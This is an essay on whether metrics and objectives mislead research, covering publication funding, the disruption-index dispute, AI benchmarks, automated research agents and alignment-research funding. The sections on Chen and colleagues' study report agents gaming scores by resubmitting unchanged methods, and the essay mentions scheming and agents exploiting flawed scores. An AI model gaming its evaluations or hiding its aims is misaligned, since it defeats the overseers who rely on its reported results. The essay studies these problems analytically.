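Australia came close to running a natural experiment on the gaming of metrics in 1995, when its government added publication counts to the formula that distributed some of the universities' research money. An article in *Nature* earned a university no more than one in an obscure journal. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, calculated that a refereed article earned A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002.

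Butler sorted scientific journals into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles, then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, that share rose by 28% in the top group, 15% in the second, 55% in the third and 100% in the bottom group. Hospitals and government laboratories, which the funding formula didn't cover, showed no similar turning point. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before.

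This looks like a response to the money, although the sums were small. In 1996 publications determined well under 1% of the universities' main operating grant. It's also a mild kind of gaming, because output rose in the best journals too. If the universities had started with 100 papers in each of the four groups and increased them by the same percentages, they would have ended with 128 papers in the top group out of 598 in total. The top group's share would have fallen from 25% to 21% even though the universities published more good papers. The stepping-stone argument depends on researchers abandoning unusual projects to write easier papers, and these figures don't show that anyone did.

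The claim that quality fell is weaker still. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) reported that Australia dropped from sixth to tenth of 11 rich countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993, and attributed the drop to a growing culture of evaluation. But universities only began reporting their publications in 1993, and the funding formula didn't reward them until 1995, so the formula can't have caused the drop. *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom, 2017) repeated the analysis over a longer period and concluded that Australian research improved in both quantity and quality after the change.

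Spain paid bonuses to individual researchers for articles in roughly the top third of journals, and Butler reports that output in the indexed journals rose, as the government had intended. China also poses a difficulty for critics of metrics. For years many of its universities paid cash for papers in prominent journals, until the government told them to stop in 2020. Yet Ke and colleagues found that China had come to produce more than its share of papers with unusual combinations of sources, though only in a few fields such as materials science, chemistry and computer science. The bonuses evidently didn't prevent this, though they may not have contributed to it.

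### The dispute over disruptive science

If metrics had been pushing scientists towards safe work for decades, one might expect published research to have become more conventional. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) reports a change of this kind in 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents. To measure it, Park and colleagues used the disruption index, or CD index:

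CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. Park and colleagues counted citations over five years. If *F* is 6, *B* is 2 and *R* is 12, the score is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2. A score of 1 means that every later paper counted cites the paper and none of its references, and −1 means that every one cites both. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which gave chemists and physicists a way to calculate electronic structure, scored −0.22. It also contributed to a Nobel Prize, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant.

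The average score in the social sciences fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010, and in the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 to 0. For drug and medical patents it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed almost constant while the literature grew much larger, so their share fell. Park and colleagues attribute the fall in scores partly to scientists' reliance on a narrower range of earlier work, and advise universities to reward quality over quantity.

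Citation counts can't have started this decline. It was steepest in the early decades, and the first large citation index for science only went on sale in 1964.

Researchers also dispute the size of the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of Park and colleagues' charts, but they were still in the averages. In the open database that Holst and colleagues used as a substitute, 97% of such papers had no listed references. They looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 did cite earlier work.

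A few such errors can have a large effect. Suppose 20% of one year's papers score 1 by mistake and the rest average 0.02. The overall average is:

0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.216

If better record-keeping later reduces the errors to 2%, the average falls to 0.04, even though science hasn't changed. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

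In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) concede the plotting error but do not accept the critics' conclusion. They say a fifth of the papers they could match in the critics' database are not research, and they list obituaries, editorials and several Dr. Seuss books among them. They found 48 of the critics' 100 sample papers in their own database. It had the correct references for 45 of these, and they had been able to exclude the other three. When they removed every paper without references from the critics' data, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. *Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works.

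The reply supports a decline, but a much smaller one than first reported. When Park and colleagues ran the critics' regression on their own data, the fall was 0.082, which they point out is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. The unadjusted falls were 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, roughly four to six times as large. The regression also adjusts for other changes in citation habits, so missing references don't explain the whole difference. The critics have softened their claim too. In the title of their *Nature* article, as given by VUB, their university in Brussels, they write that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

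Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, raise a separate problem. As reference lists get longer, later papers are more likely to cite an earlier paper's sources by coincidence, which lowers the earlier paper's disruption score. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, they think disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. But *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists dozens of studies that report a decline, including a study of 463,000 physics papers that used a measure resistant to changes in the number of references. A modest decline seems more likely than none, but neither side has shown that metrics caused it.

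It would also be unwise for a funder to reward scientists for high disruption scores. A scientist could raise hers by leaving out references.

### Benchmarks and theorems

AI researchers rely more on benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing methods, than on citations. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a benchmark as a task, a standard dataset with part held back for testing, a scoring rule and a public ranking. DARPA helped make benchmarks the normal way to judge AI research.

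Stanley and Lehman end their book with a complaint about using benchmarks to judge research. Lorica (2017), in *Effective mechanisms for searching the space of machine learning algorithms*, summarises their view that journal editors and conference organisers accept a new method if it beats existing ones on a benchmark or has provably desirable properties. An interesting idea that meets neither test goes unpublished, so nobody else can build on it. *Position* (2026) argues that machine-learning researchers still judge work by benchmark numbers or formal guarantees when they should be judging ideas.

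*Position* also cites evidence that which method wins often depends on which test the researchers chose, and that random variation between runs can be larger than the reported improvement. If so, some ideas fail to beat a benchmark through bad luck. But people tend to overrate the methods they invent, and benchmarks provide a check on this that Stanley's alternative, interestingness, does not. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Max Welling says that solid benchmarks keep the field honest.

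### How neural networks came back

Neural networks are the best test of the complaint because they came to dominate AI after many researchers had dismissed them for years. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s with support from the US Office of Naval Research. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that the simplest networks of this kind couldn't compute some elementary functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can compute these functions, but interest and funding declined anyway.

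Little is recorded about the proposals that funders turned down. The Good Science Project, an American group that campaigns for better science funding, quotes an unnamed source who says that the NIH and the NSF both refused to fund work on neural networks by Leon Cooper, a Nobel laureate in physics. The Office of Naval Research, which evaluates proposals differently, paid for it. This is only an anecdote, and both agencies refuse most proposals they receive. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a programme under Geoffrey Hinton that supported a small group of neural-network researchers while most of their colleagues preferred other methods.

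Results on a benchmark changed many researchers' minds about neural networks. In the ImageNet contest, teams trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs to name the objects in new ones, with five guesses per photograph. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, was wrong on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) calls this the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Andrew Gordon Wilson, another contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, thinks the stigma around these methods might have lasted many more years without striking results on a test everybody understood.

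The ImageNet benchmark brought neural networks back into favour, which is strong evidence against a blanket objection to metrics. Unlike a grant panel's verdict, an ImageNet score didn't depend on anyone's opinion of neural networks. Theorems, the other hurdle Stanley and Lehman describe, had helped to push neural networks out of favour.

The years before 2012 fit the stepping-stone argument better. AlexNet could win the contest only because some researchers had kept working on neural networks when other methods usually looked more promising, and some funders had let them. A rule that every step must beat the best existing method would probably have stopped some of that work, though not all of it, because neural networks were already doing very well on a benchmark for reading handwritten digits in the 1990s. AlexNet also needed a huge collection of photographs and fast graphics chips, which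 earlier researchers didn't have. The history therefore supports the modest version of the argument, that some money should go to methods that aren't winning yet. A benchmark can then show when one of them has started to win.

### Worn-out tests and a narrower field

ImageNet didn't remain a useful test for long after neural networks began winning its contest. The winning error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to about 2.3% in 2017, when the organisers ended the contest. A benchmark is little help in judging which method is better once scores approach 100%. On a test of 500 questions, two systems with the same long-run accuracy of 98% could easily score a percentage point apart by chance.

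A field that exhausts its tests quickly and keeps replacing them can't spend decades stuck on one misleading score. But new tests don't bring variety if they all reward the same thing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises a 2024 paper in which Koch and Peterson note that several families of methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after the deep-learning boom around 2014. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that suit neural networks, whose scores researchers can reliably raise by making the networks larger. On this account, neural networks got their chance through benchmarks when they were neglected, but the same benchmarks later kept rival methods from getting one. However, the rivals may also have faded because they worked less well, and nobody can tell how good they would be now with the same funding.

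Some evidence supports the worry about narrowing. In "A narrowing of AI research?" (2020), Joel Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing, and that work involving companies was less varied than academic work. The companies specialised in deep learning that needs a great deal of data and computing power. This doesn't show that benchmarks caused the narrowing, since companies also had the computers and a commercial reason to use them.

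The pattern may extend to other sciences as they adopt AI tools. "Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus" (2026), by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, examines 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but as a group they covered a 4.6% smaller range of topics. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data.

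The 4.6% contraction is a plausible case of deception without gaming. Each scientist who moves to a data-rich topic gains citations honestly, and a funder who looks only at individual records will see only improvement. However, the contraction is not large, and scientists who were already productive may have been quicker to adopt AI.

AI tools may also change which questions scientists ask within a topic. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015 the use of deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole in the health, life, physical and social sciences, while linear and logistic regression have stagnated or fallen behind. Scientists often use regression to estimate how much each factor contributes to an outcome, and deep learning mainly to predict the outcome. A hospital using deep learning might learn which patients are likely to return within a month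 but not why. Prediction is much easier to score than explanation, which is one reason to expect more of it when researchers compete on benchmarks, and even more when an automated research agent uses scores to decide which changes to keep.

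## Automated research agents: chasing a score or exploring

An automated research agent works in a loop of proposing an experiment, writing and running the code, evaluating the result, and using that evaluation to choose the next experiment. A researcher can give an agent the same question many times, with a fixed objective in some runs and none in others, which nobody could do with a national research budget. The closest studies to this comparison so far keep an objective and change other parts of the loop, such as which results guide the search or how novel a proposal must be.

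### Borrowing from software testing

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to research agents in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, whose title echoes Stanley and Lehman's book. They object that most systems use one score both to choose the next experiment and to decide whether the agent has discovered anything. Most experiments don't establish a finding, so the final score gives the agent little guidance. An agent that keeps optimising the score may also learn to exploit flaws in the score.

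The proposed alternative comes from fuzz testing, a way of finding bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. A single run rarely finds a bug, so modern fuzzers place probes at the program's branches and record which parts of the code each input reaches, a measure called coverage. Suppose a program crashes only if its input begins with three particular characters, which it checks one after another. With 256 possible characters, a random input has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of crashing it. A fuzzer that measures coverage can keep an input that passes the first check, then vary the next character. It needs about 256 tries for each character, or 768 in all.

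In software testing, code coverage guides the search for bugs, but only a crash confirms one. He and colleagues want research agents to keep guidance and confirmation separate in the same way. The signal that guides the search should be easy to compute, track real progress and be hard to game. It might record whether an experiment ruled out an explanation. The final test could be a replication or a hidden set of data, and the agent must not be able to consult it during the search.

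They cite an analysis of agents in machine-learning competitions to show why this matters. The agents submitted whichever solution did best on their own validation data. They would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had picked the solution that did best on the hidden test. Code coverage is an imperfect measure too, since the fuzzer with the most coverage doesn't always find the most bugs.

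### A hidden law of physics

He and colleagues tried their idea on DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds. An agent designs experiments, observes noisy particle paths, and submits a law of motion with an explanation. The benchmark tests the law on hidden cases, and a judge scores the explanation.

In 31 archived runs by three agents, He and colleagues found two kinds of failure. One agent submitted a law that differed from the agent's own data by 3.7 standard deviations. Another submitted a law that fitted all its observations but had the wrong force, because the agent had experimented only in conditions where the right and wrong laws make the same predictions.

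Next, He and colleagues gave an agent two readings after each experiment: how badly its current law fitted the data compared with the noise, and the range it had tried for each experimental setting. The agent had to acknowledge both in a sentence before it continued. When they had put the same readings at the top of the prompt, the agent didn't mention them for an entire run.

Both reported runs took place in a world with three hidden kinds of particle. The agent had the readings in one run but not the other, and fitted twelve laws in each.

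| Result | Without the readings | With the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit to the agent's own data | More than 20 times the noise level | About twice the noise level |
| Error on the hidden cases | Low enough to pass | 90 times smaller |
| Score for the explanation (0.75 to pass) | 0.4 | 1.0 |

In the fourth round with the readings, the agent noted that the errors in its law's predictions were still far larger than noise could explain. It stopped collecting similar data, tested whether the three kinds of particle behaved differently, and found their relative strengths.

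He and colleagues call this "an existence proof, not an evaluation". An agent can take a different course each time it runs, so one pair of runs can't show how much of the improvement came from the readings. The reading that changed the agent's course was the measure of fit, which scores how close the law is to explaining the data. The range of conditions already tried is closer to the record that novelty search keeps, but He and colleagues give no example of it redirecting the agent. Their experiment is therefore better evidence for giving a searcher an informative measure of progress than for removing its objective.

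They distinguish their method from novelty search by saying that a fuzzer reads coverage automatically from each run, while in novelty search a person has to define what counts as different behaviour. The distinction is clear in software but less clear in their physics example, where people chose both readings.

He and colleagues also acknowledge that their method works inside a declared problem and doesn't explain how an agent could change what counts as the problem or as a discovery. People would still choose the question and decide the final verdict. For example, the method might have helped a radio laboratory develop a better vacuum tube sooner, but nothing in it would have led the laboratory to a computer.

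### How AlphaEvolve keeps its options open

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's coding agent of the same name, which pursues a measured objective from start to finish. The user supplies a working program and an evaluation function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database, shows it to a language model with several others as inspiration, and asks for changes to the code. It runs and scores each new version and stores the promising ones for later rounds.

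If the database kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill up with variations on one idea. AlphaEvolve combines two techniques to prevent this. The first comes from MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that sorts candidates into groups by their features and keeps the best in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features in AlphaEvolve. The best short program can therefore survive with a score of 60, even if dozens of long ones score 90. The second technique divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly apart, so an early success on one doesn't take over the others.

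Using several scores can have a similar effect. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising several measures often gave better results on the one they cared about. They suggest that programs scoring well on different measures tend to work differently, which gives the language model more varied examples. This fits Lehman and Stanley's suggestion that several objectives may help a search escape some traps.

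On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method of this general kind had needed since 1969. A scheduling rule it found for Google recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

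These results are a problem for the strong version of the argument. Novikov and colleagues show one set of improvements to the matrix program that took 15 successive changes, and nobody knew the steps beforehand. A goal that takes that many unknown steps is ambitious by Stanley and Lehman's definition, yet AlphaEvolve reached one by pursuing it.

The published tests don't settle whether AlphaEvolve succeeded because it kept programs that weren't currently scoring highest, as a defender of the stepping-stone argument could claim. Novikov and colleagues tried a version that had the language model improve the same starting program every time, and it did worse on both problems they tested. This shows the value of building on earlier results, but they didn't test a version that did so without protecting variety.

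People also have to find a score worth optimising. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it towards valid solutions. They were escaping deception in the ordinary way, by replacing a poor measure of progress with a better one. AlphaEvolve depends on automatic scoring, so Novikov and colleagues exclude any problem that needs manual experiments.

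### Ten alignment failures with benchmarks

Some problems in alignment research can be scored automatically too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten of them, including deception, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with something harmful). The project came largely from Anthropic, and its agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

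For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and had about 30 minutes on one graphics chip to train the model. The agents could see one another's code and scores.

Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

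closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so the agents couldn't succeed by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

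Chen and colleagues used separate tests to certify the methods. They kept one benchmark hidden for each failure and used Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI model tries to provoke the failure in conversation. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also did better in almost all the audits, and they worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

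The agents reduced these failures without eliminating them. On the benchmarks they were optimising, their best method closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. The methods may also have made models worse at following instructions, as scores for this fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly harmed a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

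Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents could choose the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed error, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. Chen and colleagues therefore say this is not a direct comparison. They see the result as a reason to have agents find promising methods and people refine them.

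### Testing variety and novelty

The same project is one of the few to test exploration in research agents. During a typical run, the methods became slightly less varied while the scores kept rising. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues started five agents from five different human ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better. A varied start didn't help, but lasting variety still might, since none of the teams maintained it.

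Chen and colleagues tested novelty more directly on sycophancy and power seeking. In these runs, agents could train a model only with methods that an AI judge rated as surprising given published research. The restriction raised the best score for sycophancy and made little difference for power seeking. In the audits, the novel method was much safer than the ordinary one for power seeking, but less safe for sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. Two runs can't establish much, but they suggest that requiring novelty doesn't have to lower a search's main score by much. The agents still had an objective throughout, so the result bears at most on the modest version of the argument.

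The number of benchmarks had a clearer effect. A team that optimised only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) closed 71% of the gap on it. On two others, the same method closed 2% and −12%, making the model worse on the second. Three larger teams each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark, and their average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero. These agents pursued their scores without cheating and still missed the real goal. To fix this, Chen and colleagues added more scores.

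Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Reaching the top of the ranking may also bring little benefit. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking. For deception, the winner scored 5.7 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, and a method from the middle scored 5.4, which is well within the margin of error. Once a method does reasonably well, a funder might learn more from testing several different methods than from pushing the best score higher.

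### Open questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table have changed in ways that make a model unreliable. An agent had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for using the model and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

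The agents searched the literature, fixed faulty computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened to patch one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but the agents did the engineering themselves. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly justified experiments and to conclusions that didn't follow from the results.

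The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' early ones, but the agents dropped them after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach, and wrote a paper arguing that no solution of the kind it was looking for existed. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it used up the budget in just over two days but made many of the same mistakes.

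This resembles deception in that a disappointing early result led the agents away from ideas that might have worked, but they weren't following a misleading score. AI reviewers gave them feedback, and the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft. An agent that took those verdicts seriously would have had good reason to start again, but these agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.

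The agents could not tell a bad idea from a good idea that had been tested badly. Stanley's notion of interestingness depends on the same kind of judgement, so telling them to follow whatever seemed interesting would probably not have solved the problem.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them harsher on a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers.

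### Whether scores or cheap trials explain the difference

Claude Opus 4.8 did well in Chen and colleagues' study, where a program could score each attempt, and badly in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where nobody had defined success so precisely. The model was the same, so its underlying ability can't explain the difference. But the standards also differed, since Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve on an untrained small model, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The first group could also make about 150 attempts and report the best, while each agent in the second group submitted one paper. A fair test would give agents the same problem with and without a score, and have the same experts judge the results.

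It is also risky to assume that success on scored problems will carry over to others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise, so agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. The research would then look convincing even though it was wrong. Separating steering from certifying, as He and colleagues do, can't prevent this unless somebody has a reliable certifying test.

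Fast trials make exploration more practical. One of Chen and colleagues' teams could try about 150 methods in two days. At that rate, 100 teams would need about five days to match the 35,000 trials that novelty search took in the hard maze. An undirected search on that scale is now possible in a field with automatic tests.

But cheap trials also help an agent that goes straight for its objective. A language model can rewrite hundreds of lines of code at once, so it may jump over a bad patch that would stop a search that moves in small steps. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 makes the jump. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

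150 proposals: 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ = 14%

3,000 proposals: 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 95%

If only one proposal in a million makes the jump, 3,000 proposals have a 0.3% chance of including one that does. Direct optimisation with trials that take few resources may therefore be enough for mildly deceptive problems, but not for severely deceptive ones such as the hard maze.

The ten alignment failures don't seem to have been severely deceptive, since the agents' scores rose steadily on all of them. AlphaEvolve's designers still thought it worth protecting programs that didn't have the best scores, even though they could run thousands of trials. Together, these projects support exploring while pursuing an objective, rather than giving up the objective or always following the best score.

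This applies only where evaluation is also cheap. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, which would make each trial slow and expensive. Other failures may be so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for them, so an agent of this kind would have nothing to optimise.

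## Alignment research portfolios

Alignment research funders have to divide their money between failures that people can already measure and failures or remedies that nobody has thought of yet. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has an unusually large say in this. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that it gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, while the other funders in the digest gave about $150 million between them. Many of the digest's figures are guesses, and it counts some money twice. Still, Stanley and Lehman exempt systems in which many people pursue different goals from their argument, and a field with one dominant funder doesn't fit that exemption well.

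### How the funders choose

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes how the funder's technical team works. The team judges possible projects by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, interviews outside experts, and pitches neglected work to people who might do it. It also considers proposals that researchers send in.

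Open Philanthropy set out its technical priorities in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which listed 21 research areas, offered about $40 million, and closed that April. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas and marked three where funding would be especially hard to win. One of the three was "new moonshots", meaning entirely new research agendas for aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund ideas outside the list, but gave them lower priority. It said the list favoured areas its evaluators knew and wasn't a ranking of importance.

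The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, started with broader questions. Applicants to its Alignment Project had to address how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. *Our priority research areas* breaks these questions down into problems for particular disciplines, but also invites projects that aren't on the list. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. Open Philanthropy's list, by contrast, leaned towards what its evaluators already knew.

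According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Granted AI, which reposted the government's announcement, puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million. The round has closed, and the institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

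ARIA, the British agency that copies much of DARPA's method, started with a fixed goal and then changed it. It wanted its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to produce AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's page for applicants, £18 million would have gone to one non-profit to develop the machine learning. ARIA cancelled this part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that he probably wouldn't have chosen any of the applicants. General AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

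The programme now funds tools for proving that software does what its designers specified, and applies them to cybersecurity. Dalrymple points out that DARPA showed about a decade ago that such proofs can make software secure. ARIA has therefore exchanged a distant objective for a nearer one that already has a working prototype and a known mechanism. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with the next deadline on 31 October 2026.

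The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies more on individual judgement. It advises the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Its evaluators, called recommenders, work in a main track and two smaller ones on freedom and fairness. Tallinn gives guidance on his priorities, but applicants propose their own work. The fund also has separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

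At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, and Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender. The fund doesn't rank organisations by averaging everyone's scores. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows the results for 88 awards, which make up most of a $34.33 million total. An artificial "mean" recommender, which averaged everyone's estimates, recommended nothing for 57 of them. Thirty awards came entirely from one of the three tracks. The Freedom Track recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, while the Main Track recommended $46,000 and the mean recommender recommended nothing.

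On these figures, a few enthusiastic people could win an organisation a large award without general agreement. Averaging would not necessarily have rejected those 57 awards, because each recommender distributed only about a tenth of the money on average, and an organisation that others had already funded had less use for more money. All 88 awards were for general support, so the recipients didn't have to promise a particular project.

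AI laboratories publish less about how they divide their own research budgets. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic describes a portfolio meant to be useful whether alignment turns out to be easy, hard or impossible. OpenAI tried a more objective-driven approach. In July 2023 it announced a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI disbanded the team the following May after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power. The project ended too early to show whether the goal itself was misleading.

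| Funder | Sum | Starting point | Unlisted ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million in 2025 for AI safety as a whole | Its own research, and a list of 21 areas in its 2025 call | Accepted, with lower priority |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | Over £27 million in its first round | Two broad questions and lists by discipline | Invited |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million for the programme | One goal, revised in 2025 and 2026 | Only within the goal |
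| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million to $40 million expected in 2026 | Applicants' proposals and Tallinn's priorities | Invited |
| Laboratories | No comparable figures | The company's own research agenda | Mostly through outside funds they support |

### A field without an agreed solution

Stanley and Lehman's argument should apply best where nobody knows which steps lead to the goal, and parts of alignment research fit that description. Open Philanthropy distinguished two problems. The first is making AI systems with roughly human abilities safe enough to use, which researchers can study on current models, for example by looking for prompts that make a model misbehave. The second is finding methods that still work when AI systems are much more capable than the people supervising them. Open Philanthropy wasn't confident that any existing technique would, and didn't expect the remaining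 work to be straightforward engineering.

The first problem looks much more suitable for a goal-directed programme, judging by the signs that separated Apollo from the war on cancer. Nobody has a working prototype or an agreed mechanism for the second. Yet Open Philanthropy set its highest bar for new agendas there, and it required applicants to say how their agenda would deal with scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its overseers. Some caution is sensible because evaluators can't easily recognise a good proposal in an area they don't know, but it could also make a funder miss the approach it needs.

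Some of the field's tools did come from research with other aims. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field were trying to explain why cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to edges. They wrote a program that described patches of photographs using a set of features, and it had to use as few features as possible for each patch. In a common form of this method, sparse coding, the program minimises:

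‖*x* − (*a*₁*φ*₁ + *a*₂*φ*₂ + …)‖² + *λ*(|*a*₁| + |*a*₂| + …)

Here *x* is the patch, each *φ* is a feature, and each *a* is the amount of that feature in the patch. The first part penalises inaccurate descriptions, the second penalises using many features, and *λ* controls the balance between them. Olshausen and Field's program learned features that looked like short edges, much like the patterns the brain cells respond to.

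*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), applied a related method to language models. It replaced the patch of photograph with the activity of a model's artificial neurons, and used a small network to calculate the amounts. Anthropic's similar work from the same year, *Towards Monosemanticity*, broke down the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Many had a recognisable subject, such as DNA sequences or legal language. Researchers hoped to use such features to detect a model's hidden intentions.

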